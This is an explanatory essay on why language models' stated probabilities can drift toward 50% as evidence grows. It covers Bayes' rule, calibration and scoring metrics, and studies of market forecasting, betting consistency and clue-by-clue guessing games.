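# Why a language model may hedge more when it is given more evidence

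## Commitment, hedging and what evidence should do to a probability

When a language model answers a yes-or-no question with a probability, more evidence should, on average, move that probability towards the truth. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, reported a small model whose probabilities moved back towards 50% instead. The correct answer was yes for 11 of the 40 questions. On those 11, the model answered exactly 50% four times when the prompt contained two prices, and nine times when it contained a full panel of market indicators.

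A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Aggarwal fine-tuned (further trained) a small one on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Forty questions and one model are limited evidence, and the shift toward hedging may be a quirk of that model. Whether the shift is odd depends on how evidence should change a probability, which probability theory defines precisely.

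### Committing, hedging and declining

One of Aggarwal's market panels lists Bitcoin's price as $68,853.96 and its price ten trading days earlier as $75,770.21. Suppose we ask a model for the probability that the price rose over those ten days. If it answers 5%, it has committed to "no", which is correct. If it answers 50%, it has hedged by giving a probability that favors neither side. If it replies that nobody can tell, it has declined.

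Hedging and declining to answer look similar but go wrong in different ways. Aggarwal points out that a 50% forecast is neither right nor wrong about direction, because it favors neither one. Declining implies that the question cannot be answered, which is false when both prices are given.

Researchers draw these distinctions differently, which can change results considerably. Aggarwal counts any decision to answer as a "commitment", even if the answer is 50%. By that definition, twelve large models given the full panel committed on 54.0% of unpredictable market questions. The figure is 7.5% if a commitment must be at least 15 points from 50%. The small model answered all 40 of its answerable questions, so the change in its answers is visible only under the narrower definition, which requires an answer clearly on one side of 50%. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models abstain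 when they should, counts both "I am not sure" and "I don't know" as abstentions. Combining hedges with refusals can obscure differences in accuracy. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about video from partial evidence, separated definite answers, hedged guesses and refusals, and the definite answers were right more often than the guesses by 16 to 44 percentage points.

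An answerable question is one whose correct answer anybody could work out from the material in the prompt, like the one about the past ten days. An unknowable question, such as whether Bitcoin will be higher in 30 days, will have an answer, but no information available today can settle it. Declining to answer is sensible for an unknowable question, and so is saying 50% if the outcome is close to a coin flip, but neither is a good reply to an answerable question.

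Some questions are unanswerable only because they leave out a fact. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) turned a question about which tribe Geronimo led into "Of which tribe was this chief?" Restoring the name makes the question answerable again, whereas no added fact would settle the 30-day forecast. Researchers apply the technical terms for this distinction differently. Aggarwal calls the forecast "aleatoric" (due to chance) and the missing name "epistemic" (due to ignorance), while *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) classes underspecified questions as aleatoric.

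### A stated probability is a piece of text

A language model produces a stated probability, such as "90%", the same way it produces any other text. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word, a fragment of a word or a digit) and writes one of them. These token probabilities are internal, and the user normally never sees them. The digits of a stated probability have token probabilities too, so a "9" may have been nearly certain or only slightly more likely than an "8". *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) observes that the written number discards this information.

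*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, concludes from this that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. That is probably too strong, since stated numbers do carry information, but they also reflect habits found in text, such as rounding. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that on questions about life expectancy, ordinary chat models gave round numbers about 91% of the time, compared with about 61% for models that reason at length before answering. A stated probability can therefore jump between a few common values without taking any value in between.

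A model's token probabilities are not necessarily a truer measure of its confidence than the probability it states. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answer fixed and measured the token probability of that answer after different preceding texts. Right answers had higher token probabilities than wrong ones in about 57% of pairs after a bare question, and in about 76% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated probabilities were higher for the right answer in 70% of pairs, so which measure looked better depended on the text before the answer. The two measures also seem to contain partly different information. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), each helped to predict whether a model would abstain even when the analysis already included the other.

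Hedging in words, such as "probably" and "may", is related to the stated number but is measured separately. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on such words. The models ranked them much as people do, though they put "possible" at about 51%, against a human average of about 37%. Knowing what these words mean does not ensure that a model uses them when it should. When Sadi and colleagues looked at the hedges that five models produced without prompting, 75.3% of the wrong answers had none.

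Words can also express a distinction that a single number hides. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) separates how likely an event is from how uncertain that estimate is. Someone who has watched a coin land heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses and someone who has no idea what the question is about will both say 50%.

### What Bayes' rule requires

Let H be the claim that the answer is yes, and E some new material. P(H) is the probability of H before the material arrives, called the prior, and P(H|E) is the probability of H afterwards, called the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

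P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

The fraction on the right compares how likely the material is if the answer is yes with how likely it is overall. If the material is equally likely under either answer, the fraction equals 1 and the probability should not change. Such material is placebo evidence, which only lengthens the prompt. Diagnostic evidence is more likely under one answer than the other, so it should change the probability.

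Irrelevant evidence should leave a probability unchanged, but it can lower a model's stated confidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, passages that belonged to other questions. Average stated confidence fell in five of the six combinations of model and question set, for instance from 85% to 71% for GPT-3.5 on science questions. Some of that fall may be justified, because accuracy fell too (from 67% to 53% in the same test), and a model should be less confident when an irrelevant passage has made its answers less reliable. But a model that followed Bayes' rule would have ignored the passages, so neither its accuracy nor its confidence would have fallen.

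Even good diagnostic evidence can lower the probability a person gives to the truth, so more evidence does not always bring more confidence. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) gives an example with a die. Alice assigns a probability of 0.1 to the die being loaded, in which case a five comes up one time in five instead of one in six. Suppose the die is loaded and she throws it once. Four times out of five she sees something other than a five, and her probability that it is loaded drops to about 0.096. One time in five she sees a five, and the probability rises to about 0.118. Her belief in the truth usually falls, but its average after the throw is 0.10064, slightly higher than before.

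Hart and Rinott (2020) give a short proof in *Posterior Probabilities* that this holds in general. Write p for the prior P(H) and q for the posterior P(H|E), which varies with the evidence that turns up.

1. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives P(E|H) = (q/p) × P(E). If H is true, evidence that favours H turns up more often than it does overall, by exactly the factor q/p.
2. To average the posterior over the evidence that turns up when H is true, weight each q by P(E|H). By step 1 that is the same as averaging q × (q/p) over all evidence. So E[P(H|E) given H] = E[P(H|E)²] / P(H), where E[ ] stands for an average.
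3. Averaged over all evidence, whatever the truth, q comes to exactly p. (Adding up P(E) × P(H|E) over every possible E just reassembles P(H).)
4. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so E[q²] ≥ p². Dividing by p gives E[P(H|E)²] / P(H) ≥ P(H).

The two sides are equal only if q is the same whatever evidence turns up, which means the evidence is uninformative. Otherwise, the evidence raises the expected probability of the truth.

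For example, suppose the prior probability of yes is 0.5 and a signal, either "yes" or "no", is right 80% of the time. A "yes" signal raises the probability of yes to 0.8, and a "no" signal lowers it to 0.2. If the true answer is yes, the signal is "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, so the expected probability of the truth is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The formula gives the same result, since the average of q² is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.34, and 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68.

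A second, independent signal of the same quality raises the expectation to about 0.76. But the two signals disagree 32% of the time, and a perfect reasoner then assigns a probability of exactly 0.5. In half of those cases the first signal was correct, so even a perfect reasoner has gone from 0.8 to 0.5 on a question whose answer is yes.

The guarantee holds only if the reasoner has the likelihoods right and the average covers all the ways H can be true, weighted by their prior probabilities. Hart and Rinott construct a case with three equally likely states, two of which count as "yes", so the prior probability of "yes" is 0.667. In one of the two yes-states, the average posterior falls to 0.657. An experimenter who tests only a particular kind of question whose answer is yes could therefore see the average probability fall even when the reasoner updates correctly.

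A fall in probability in one case proves nothing, because the added evidence may have happened to point the wrong way. That cannot explain an average fall on answerable questions. Once the material settles a question, the probability of the right answer should be close to 100%, and further true material should not lower it. Aggarwal's two prices already contained the answer, so the other indicators would not have affected a perfect reasoner. The change on those 11 questions therefore needs another explanation, even if it turns out to be particular to one small model. Models can respond to evidence in the expected direction. *StartLux-Decision* (2026), which trained models to give calibrated probabilities, found that removing the supporting evidence lowered the probability of the supported answer in 90–97% of cases.

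### Calibrated and useless

Calibration is one of the measures needed to grade stated probabilities. It is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated model gives each of ten events a 70% probability, about seven should happen. The eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested gave their preferred answers an average probability of 88% but were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by nine percentage points.

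Discrimination is how well the numbers separate the yes cases from the no cases. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen yes case got a higher number than a randomly chosen no case, with ties counting as half. Suppose two yes cases got 80% and 50%, and two no cases got 60% and 20%. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, all but 50% against 60%, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Studies of confidence often compute AUROC for right answers against wrong ones instead, as Kim and Kang do, and the two versions can differ on the same data.

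The Brier score comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a paper on grading weather forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster states s, the expected score is (s − p)² + p(1 − p). This is smallest when s equals p, so stating a higher or lower probability than p makes the expected score worse.

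Four forecasters answer the same twenty questions, ten with the answer yes and ten with the answer no. Three see the 80% signal from the earlier example, which is right on eight questions of each kind. The fourth ignores it. The calibration gap in the table is the average distance between a stated probability and how often events given that probability came true.

| Forecaster | Calibration gap | AUROC | Brier score |
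|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the signal as it is (80% or 20%) | 0 points | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Exaggerates it (95% or 5%) | 15 points | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Waters it down (60% or 40%) | 20 points | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Always says 50% | 0 points | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The last forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since half of the events given 50% happened, but the forecasts are useless. The problem isn't specific to 50%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same point about a model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time.

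A model that drifts towards 50% as its prompt grows would move from the first row of the table to the third and then to the fourth. AUROC does not change at the first step, because the order of the probabilities stays the same. The calibration gap moves away from zero at the first step, but returns to zero once every answer is 50%. Only the Brier score gets worse at both steps.

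## Twelve large models shown market data

Besides the small model, Aggarwal tested twelve large ones, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by showing them market data without training them further. The more data these models saw, the more often they answered questions that nobody can answer. The small model, which Aggarwal had trained to decline such questions, instead hedged more on answerable ones when the prompt held more data.

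### More answers, but similar probabilities

The main experiment used 40 questions about whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later. The answer was yes for half of them, and all the dates fell after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the results. Each prompt let the model give a probability, search the web (which could not return anything about the future), or decline because the outcome is unpredictable.

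The models chose to answer 6.5% of the time when given only the question, 14.8% when the prompt also included two prices, and 54.0% when it included a full panel of indicators. A longer prompt alone did not raise the rate, which fell to 3.5% when the panel visibly belonged to a different company.

The stated probabilities moved much less. Their average distance from 50% was 4.7 points for the bare question and 7.7 points for the full panel. This comparison is rough because the prompt asked for a probability only if the model chose to answer. The first average presumably covers about 31 answers and the second 257, from different mixes of models and questions.

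Most of the added answers were therefore close to 50%, which is why so few of them count as commitments under the stricter definition. A model that says 53% about a coin flip has not misled anyone by much. But Aggarwal argues that it should have declined to answer, and there is good evidence that the models could have. When told to classify each question before acting, they labelled it irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time with the full panel. Across the full-panel and bare prompts, they answered only 4 of the 910 questions they had labelled that way. These instructions cut the answer rate with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long paragraph telling the models to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%.

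The amount of data also mattered. In a smaller test with seven models and sixteen cryptocurrency events, the answer rate was 0% with no indicators, 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven. When the models did answer, their probabilities were on average 3.5 points away from 50% with two indicators and 7.0 points away with seven. The small model's probabilities had instead moved towards 50%.

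Aggarwal found the same rise in answering outside the stock market. From the bare question to the heaviest panel, the answering rate rose from 9.4% to 34.7% for cryptocurrencies and from 4.2% to 36.8% for sports fixtures. It rose from 9.1% to 55.7% for rain ten days ahead, but the heaviest rain panel included a real forecast of the chance of rain, so a model that repeated the forecast may have been behaving sensibly.

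### Panels of invented numbers

A real panel might contain a weak clue about future prices, which would give the models some reason to answer. To test this, Aggarwal took 24 combinations of asset and date and swapped in numbers from the same asset on other dates, keeping each panel consistent so that the models could not detect the swap by arithmetic.

The twelve models answered 24.5% of the time with a thin panel and 37.6% with a full panel of real data. The rate was 38.3% when the six technical indicators were replaced and 36.8% when everything but the asset's name was replaced. The last figure is 0.8 points below the rate for real data, with a 90% interval from 4.5 points below to 2.7 above. Aggarwal calls these two rates equivalent because the interval stays within five points of zero, though he chose that margin after seeing an estimate.

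The thin panel showed the real price, the change over seven days, a momentum indicator and trading volume, though Aggarwal sometimes describes it as no panel at all. The rise of 12 or 13 points therefore comes from adding indicators to a panel that already had some.

The swap shows that the models did not need true information to become more willing to answer, but not why they became more willing. Aggarwal thinks the panel's professional look is responsible, but a model that wrongly treated technical indicators as good predictors would also respond equally to real and invented ones, since it couldn't tell them apart.

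The averages also hide large differences between models.

| Models | Thin panel | Full panel, real | Full panel, indicators invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 4–17% | 4–17% |
| Two OpenAI models, Gemma | 88–100% | 88–100% | 88–100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.7-plus, two Grok models | 0% | 0% | 0% |

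The three Claude models together went from 1.4% to 40.3% when the real panel grew, accounting for almost ten of the thirteen percentage points in the overall rise. Qwen's zeros mean little, because 75% of its replies were unreadable and Aggarwal counted those as not answering. The models' rates also changed between tests. In the separate test on cryptocurrencies, sport and weather, Haiku answered none of the unknowable questions under the heaviest panel and Opus answered 86.1% of them, reversing their order in the table.

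### Less accurate probabilities

If the 40 price questions were unpredictable, the AUROC of the stated probabilities should have been about 0.5 whatever the prompt contained. It was 0.417 for the bare question, 0.403 with two prices and 0.346 with the full panel. An AUROC of 0.346 means that a share that rose had usually received a lower probability than one that did not. The price rose 35.3% of the time when the stated probability was 55–65% and 66.7% of the time when it was 35–45%.

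The steady decline is uncertain. With only about 31 answers to the bare question, guessing would produce an AUROC of 0.417 or lower about one time in five. The full-panel figure is more certain, with a 95% interval from 0.280 to 0.413, but it may reflect the market as much as the models. The models mostly expected recent trends to continue, and they agreed with each other 90% of the time on a given question. If prices happened to reverse in that period, nearly all of the models would have been wrong together. The 257 answers about 40 questions therefore amount to far fewer than 257 independent tests.

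The Brier score for the full panel was 0.281, worse than the 0.250 that a model would get by always predicting 50%. To find out what was wrong with the probabilities, Aggarwal split this score into parts using CORP, a method for checking forecasts that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) proposed in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*.

1. Sort the stated probabilities from lowest to highest, and note how often the event happened at each value.
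2. Wherever a higher stated probability goes with a lower frequency, merge the neighbouring groups and give them their joint frequency. Repeat until the frequencies never fall as the stated probabilities rise.
3. Replace every stated probability with the frequency of its group, and compute the Brier score again.

The new score shows how well the forecaster would have done if each number had meant what it turned out to mean. Comparing it with the original score, and with the score for always stating the overall frequency of yes, gives three quantities:

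- Miscalibration (MCB) is the original score minus the new one.
- Discrimination (DSC) is the score for always stating the overall frequency, minus the new one.
- Uncertainty (UNC) is the score for always stating the overall frequency.

The Brier score equals miscalibration (MCB) minus discrimination (DSC) plus uncertainty (UNC). For the large models with the full panel, that is 0.0391 − 0.0081 + 0.2500, or 0.281. Miscalibration raised the score nearly five times as much as discrimination lowered it. Even the best possible recalibration of this kind would have brought the score down only to about 0.242, barely better than the 0.250 of a constant forecast.

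That discrimination figure can be small even when the probabilities separate rises from falls, because CORP discrimination is low for forecasts that point the wrong way. The two groups above, with 96 answers of 35–45% and 85 answers of 55–65%, did separate rises from falls to some extent, but the lower probabilities went with the higher frequency. Step 2 therefore merges the groups at 51.9%, and their discrimination is zero. If we reversed every forecast, so that 40% became 60%, the groups would stay separate and their discrimination would be about 0.025.

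Discrimination can also come out too high, because the method fits its corrected probabilities to the same outcomes it then uses to score them. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026), which applies CORP to a different problem, warns that this can inflate the results from a small sample. Random guesses will usually get a discrimination slightly above zero and can never get a negative one.

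Aggarwal relied on CORP because the more common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), gave unstable results. ECE groups similar probabilities into bins, such as 40–50%, and calculates the calibration gap using the average probability in each bin. On the full-panel answers, ECE was 0.079 with five bins, 0.211 with ten and 0.208 with fifteen. A reader who saw only the five-bin figure might conclude that the models were fairly well calibrated.

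Suppose, for example, that a model answers 45% for half of its questions, and those events happen 65% of the time. It answers 55% for the other half, and those events happen 35% of the time. With five equal bins, both answers fall between 40% and 60%. The average answer is 50% and half of the events happen, so the measured error is zero. With ten bins, the two answers fall into separate bins, and the measured error is 0.20. Errors in opposite directions probably cancelled in a similar way in Aggarwal's data.

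Forecasters have long had this problem. When Dimitriadis and colleagues graded forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, the forecasts' calibration looked very different with nine, ten and eleven bins. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) therefore recommends replacing ECE with CORP's miscalibration measure.

### Questions the panel could answer

All of these results concern unknowable questions, so they cannot show whether large models hedge more on answerable ones. Aggarwal also asked the twelve models 72 answerable questions, 24 each about cryptocurrencies, sport and weather. A typical question was whether an indicator printed in the panel was above 42.6. The correct answer was yes for half of the questions.

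The models did not decline any of the 864 prompts. Of their 859 readable answers, one was wrong, an accuracy of 99.9%. The study therefore reports no hedging like the small model's in the large models, which could clearly find a fact in the panel.

However, it does not rule out a milder version. Aggarwal reports how often the models declined and how often they were right on these questions, but does not analyze the probabilities they stated. A model that said 60% every time the answer was yes would still have a perfect score. The questions also came only with the heaviest panel of data, so there is no lighter prompt to compare them with.

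The accuracy figure limits how often the large models can have answered exactly 50% when the correct answer was yes. Aggarwal scored the small model's answers by counting anything above 50% as yes and everything else as no, so a reply of exactly 50% was an error on those questions. If he scored the large models the same way, they can have given that reply at most once in roughly 430 chances. The small model, with its full panel, gave it on 9 of 11 questions whose answer was yes. A 50% reply counted as correct when the answer was no, so the score can't show how often the large models gave one on those questions. Aggarwal has released the raw outputs, so anyone could find out by tabulating the probabilities.

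### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

In Aggarwal's main experiment, the decision to answer changed by 48 points while the stated probabilities changed by about three. He concludes that evaluators should examine models' behavior as well as their statements. Other researchers have tested directly whether the two agree.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities on 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave each model an imaginary $100, showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet. A model should bet on yes if its own probability of yes is higher than the market's, for example 55.4% against 45.4%. To maximise the logarithm of its money, one of the two goals the researchers set, it should then stake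 (0.554 − 0.454) / (1 − 0.454) of the $100, or about $18.30.

No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the right amount than a bet of zero would have been. Lack of skill at betting explains only part of this, because most of the models bet correctly on a fair coin. A better objection is that a model may have formed a new estimate once it saw the market's number. The betting prompt included an instruction to make its own estimate first, and Kim and Kang's results show how much a model's confidence can depend on the preceding text.

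Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they changed them. A consistent model should keep its answer more often when it is more confident. They measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means that a model always keeps its answers more often as its confidence rises. GPT-4o scored 0.84 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. The confidence values came from token probabilities, so the test is weaker evidence about the confidence that models state.

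Another of their experiments found an effect similar to the one Aggarwal saw in the small model. They gave models half-complete medical records and calculated the probability of diabetes from the models' token probabilities, then revealed the remaining measurements and calculated it again. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first. The experiment doesn't show whether the probabilities moved towards 50%.

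The choice between answering and declining is closer to Aggarwal's main experiment. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models one point for a right answer and nothing for declining, and deducted λ points for a wrong answer. If a model's confidence is c, its expected score from answering is c − (1 − c)λ, so it should answer only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is about 91% for a penalty of 10 points and about 99% for a penalty of 100.

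The models hardly ever declined to answer, whatever the penalty. GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence on a set of very hard exam questions was 51%, yet at penalties of 10 or more its decisions matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. When Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to the stated confidence themselves, all ten models scored better on those questions, so the stated confidence was useful even though the models had not acted on it.

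Other evidence suggests a closer link between a model's confidence and its decisions. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a model's reported confidence predicts whether it will answer or abstain better than it predicts whether the answer is right. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that models made roughly rational decisions about which tasks to attempt, given their own estimates of success, and that their mistakes came from estimates that were too high. These results conflict with Wang and colleagues' only if we expect one rule to cover every kind of decision. A model may use its confidence to choose tasks and still have a strong tendency to answer exam questions.

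Newer models may also be more consistent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for three probabilities and thirteen yes-or-no decisions, and checked whether a single underlying number could account for all sixteen replies. For the most capable models, it largely could. In the best of them, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other replies together.

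Smolin and Wilder also worded the same decision in different ways, for instance as a bet and as a rule to act above a given probability. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was worded as a bet, which might explain some of the mismatches that Pal and colleagues found. Such differences were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder illustrate.

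Reasoning before acting also seems to help. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an open model, gpt-oss-20b, move through a small maze, and estimated its beliefs from its internal activity. They measured how much worse each move was than the best move given those beliefs, on a scale of value inferred from the model's own choices. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Its beliefs became less precise as it reasoned, so the improvement did not come from more precise beliefs about the maze. The study tested one model in one maze, and the model did not state its beliefs as probabilities.

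Aggarwal's twelve models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, are no longer the newest. Aggarwal repeated the invented-panel test with seven of them on 48 new events and again found little difference between real and invented indicators (2.6 points, 90% interval −0.7 to 5.9). Nobody else appears to have repeated the test on later models. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that later models' stated probabilities would be a better guide to their decisions, but Smolin and Wilder's prompts did not test when a model declines to answer.

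## Guessing games in which clues arrive one at a time

Aggarwal's tests of large models do not show how the models' stated probabilities change as evidence on an answerable question grows. Guessing games come closer to testing this, because the answer is fixed and each clue should make it easier to find. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, measured the confidence of four models after every clue in four sets of such games. Stated confidence usually rose, with a few exceptions that differed between models.

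An answer of 50% is a hedge on a yes-or-no question like Aggarwal's, but in a game with dozens of possible cities, 50% for one city is high confidence. The games can therefore show whether confidence falls as evidence grows, but not whether a model hedges in Aggarwal's sense.

### How the games work

Two of the four sets come from quizbowl, a team quiz in which players may interrupt a question as soon as they know the answer. The hardest clues come first, so that better players can answer earlier (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018, *Trick Me If You Can*). That paper's set, TrickMe, contains 1,213 questions by quiz enthusiasts who tried to fool computers without making the questions harder for people. For *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) hired experts to write 243 similar questions, with 1,236 sentences of clues in total. One question, whose answer is the surname Coltrane,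 starts with a musician who arranged parts of Stravinsky's *The Firebird* and ends with the harpist Alice and the album *Giant Steps*. Each sentence in GRACE points to only one answer, so a player who knew enough could answer after the first one.

Zhang and colleagues built the other two sets, in which many answers fit at first. In 20Q the secret is usually an everyday thing, and each clue answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether it is larger than a book. In GUESS the secret is a city, and the questions are open, such as what its climate is like. They made each game as follows:

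1. One language model, the Hinter, receives the secret and gives one helpful but not too obvious clue per turn.
2. A second model, the Guesser, names its best guess and reports whether other answers still fit.
3. The game ends when the guess is right and the Guesser reports that nothing else fits, so a lucky guess is not enough.
4. The researchers discard any game that never reaches this point.

This left 226 secrets in 20Q, with about eight clues per game, and 223 cities in GUESS, with about seven. Every remaining game is solvable in the sense that one model solved it, but the clues may also fit other answers that the Guesser overlooked.

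The four models in the experiment read the same finished conversations, cut off after each clue, and gave a best guess each time. They did not choose any questions, so a model could not end up with poor evidence by asking poor ones.

### Five ways to measure confidence

The models were two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B), where the number gives the model's size in billions of parameters. All four date from 2024 and are far behind current models. Zhang and colleagues measured their confidence in an answer in five ways:

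- **Plain stated confidence:** the model rates the answer from 0 to 100.
- **Stated confidence after reasoning:** the model thinks step by step before giving the number.
- **Self-consistency:** the model answers the question repeatedly, for example 20 times, and the confidence is the share of replies that match the answer.
- **P(True):** the model has to label the answer true or false, and the confidence is the token probability of "true".
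- **P(Sufficient):** the model has to say whether the clues are enough to conclude that this answer is the right one, and the confidence is the token probability of "yes".

Zhang and colleagues introduced the last measure, P(Sufficient), which is the probability that the clues are enough to determine the answer, rather than that a guess is right. If one city has a 90% chance and another has 10%, the clues do not yet suffice, and P(Sufficient) should be low.

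### Kendall's τ and InfoECE

Kendall's τ (tau) measures whether confidence tends to rise during a game. It is the number of pairs of turns in which confidence rose from the earlier turn to the later one, minus the number in which it fell, divided by the total number of pairs. If a model states 60%, 80%, 70% and 90% after four successive clues, confidence rises in five of the six pairs and falls in one (from 80% to 70%), so τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Zhang and colleagues average τ over all games and multiply it by 100, so their scores range from −100 (confidence always fell) to 100 (it always rose).

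Pairs with equal confidence count as neither rises nor falls, but they stay in the total. A model that states 90%, 90%, 90% and 95% therefore gets a τ of 0.5, although its confidence never fell. Such ties are common in stated confidence because models tend to give round numbers. τ also ignores the size of a change, so confidence that falls at every step scores −1 whether it drops from 90% to 87% or from 90% to zero.

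InfoECE measures calibration at each stage of a game. It divides each turn's number by the length of the game, so the third clue of six and the fourth of eight both count as halfway. It then groups turns by stage, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. Suppose there are two groups, and in the first half of each game a model is 80% confident and right 10% of the time, a gap of 70 points. In the second half it is 84% confident and right 40% of the time, a gap of 44 points. The InfoECE is 57 points, even though confidence rose as it should.

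Like other calibration measures, InfoECE can miss a lack of discrimination.

### Confidence in the guess and in the truth

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models at every turn how confident they were in the true answer, regardless of what they had guessed. The table gives τ for plain stated confidence, first in the current guess and then in the true answer.

| Model | 20Q | GUESS | GRACE | TrickMe |
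|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.4 / 37.6 | −6.6 / 46.9 | 52.2 / 49.6 | 54.6 / 52.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.6 / 43.7 | 16.9 / −11.2 | 47.1 / 60.5 | 44.5 / 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.1 / 76.4 | 27.0 / 47.8 | 55.6 / 77.5 | 56.4 / 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68.0 / 77.7 | 52.8 / 74.1 | 72.6 / 79.0 | 71.3 / 78.9 |

Confidence in the current guess tended to rise in 14 of the 16 cases, most strongly for Qwen2.5 72B. The two exceptions, Llama 3.1 8B on 20Q and on GUESS, are small. A τ of −6.4 means that falls outnumbered rises by about six in every hundred pairs.

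This model's bigger problem was overconfidence. In a related test on the same games, its stated confidence averaged about 90% before the next clue, so it had little room to rise. Over all turns, the model was right 25% of the time in 20Q and 15% in GUESS. The other models were overconfident too. InfoECE for plain stated confidence ranged from 39 to 75 points.

A model can also be right to become less confident in its current guess. Suppose the clues so far are that the city is tropical and in Southeast Asia. The model gives Singapore a probability of 60%, and Bogor, Chiang Mai, Mandalay and Vientiane 10% each. The next clue is that the city is inland. That rules out Singapore, and the other four rise to 25% each. Whichever one the model now guesses, its confidence has dropped from 60% to 25%. If the answer is Bogor, the probability it gives the correct answer has risen from 10% to 25%.

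For a well-calibrated model, such falls cannot outweigh the rises on average. The clue would have been "coastal" six times in ten, raising Singapore to 100%. The expected confidence in the guess after the clue is therefore 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 25%, or 70%, which is higher than before. But τ counts rises and falls regardless of size, and there is an extra reason for an overconfident model to lower its confidence. A slightly negative τ for the guess is therefore weak evidence of a mistake.

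The true answer makes for a better test, because good evidence should raise its probability on average, as Hart and Rinott's proof shows. If each clue is a plain fact that only rules out wrong candidates, the probability of the truth should never fall at all, since whatever the eliminated candidates lose goes to those that remain. (Vaguer clues, such as "typically found indoors", can still mislead.)

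On this test, plain stated confidence tended to rise in 15 of 16 cases. Both negative values for Llama 3.1 8B became clearly positive, so the model was not losing confidence in the right answer. τ was higher for the truth than for the guess in 13 of the 16 cases, whereas Zhang and colleagues' summary suggests that it was higher in all of them.

The remaining exception, Llama 3.1 70B on GUESS, is the result most like that of Aggarwal's small model. Its stated confidence in the right city tended to fall as the clues accumulated (τ of −11.2), and having it reason first barely helped (τ of 1.6). But it named the right city more often as the game went on, with a τ of 62.8 for self-consistency, and P(Sufficient) also tended to rise, with a τ of 86.6.

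Zhang and colleagues do not report the same test for wrong answers. A model might grow more confident in any city that fits the clues, in which case its confidence in the right city would rise without distinguishing that city from the others that fit.

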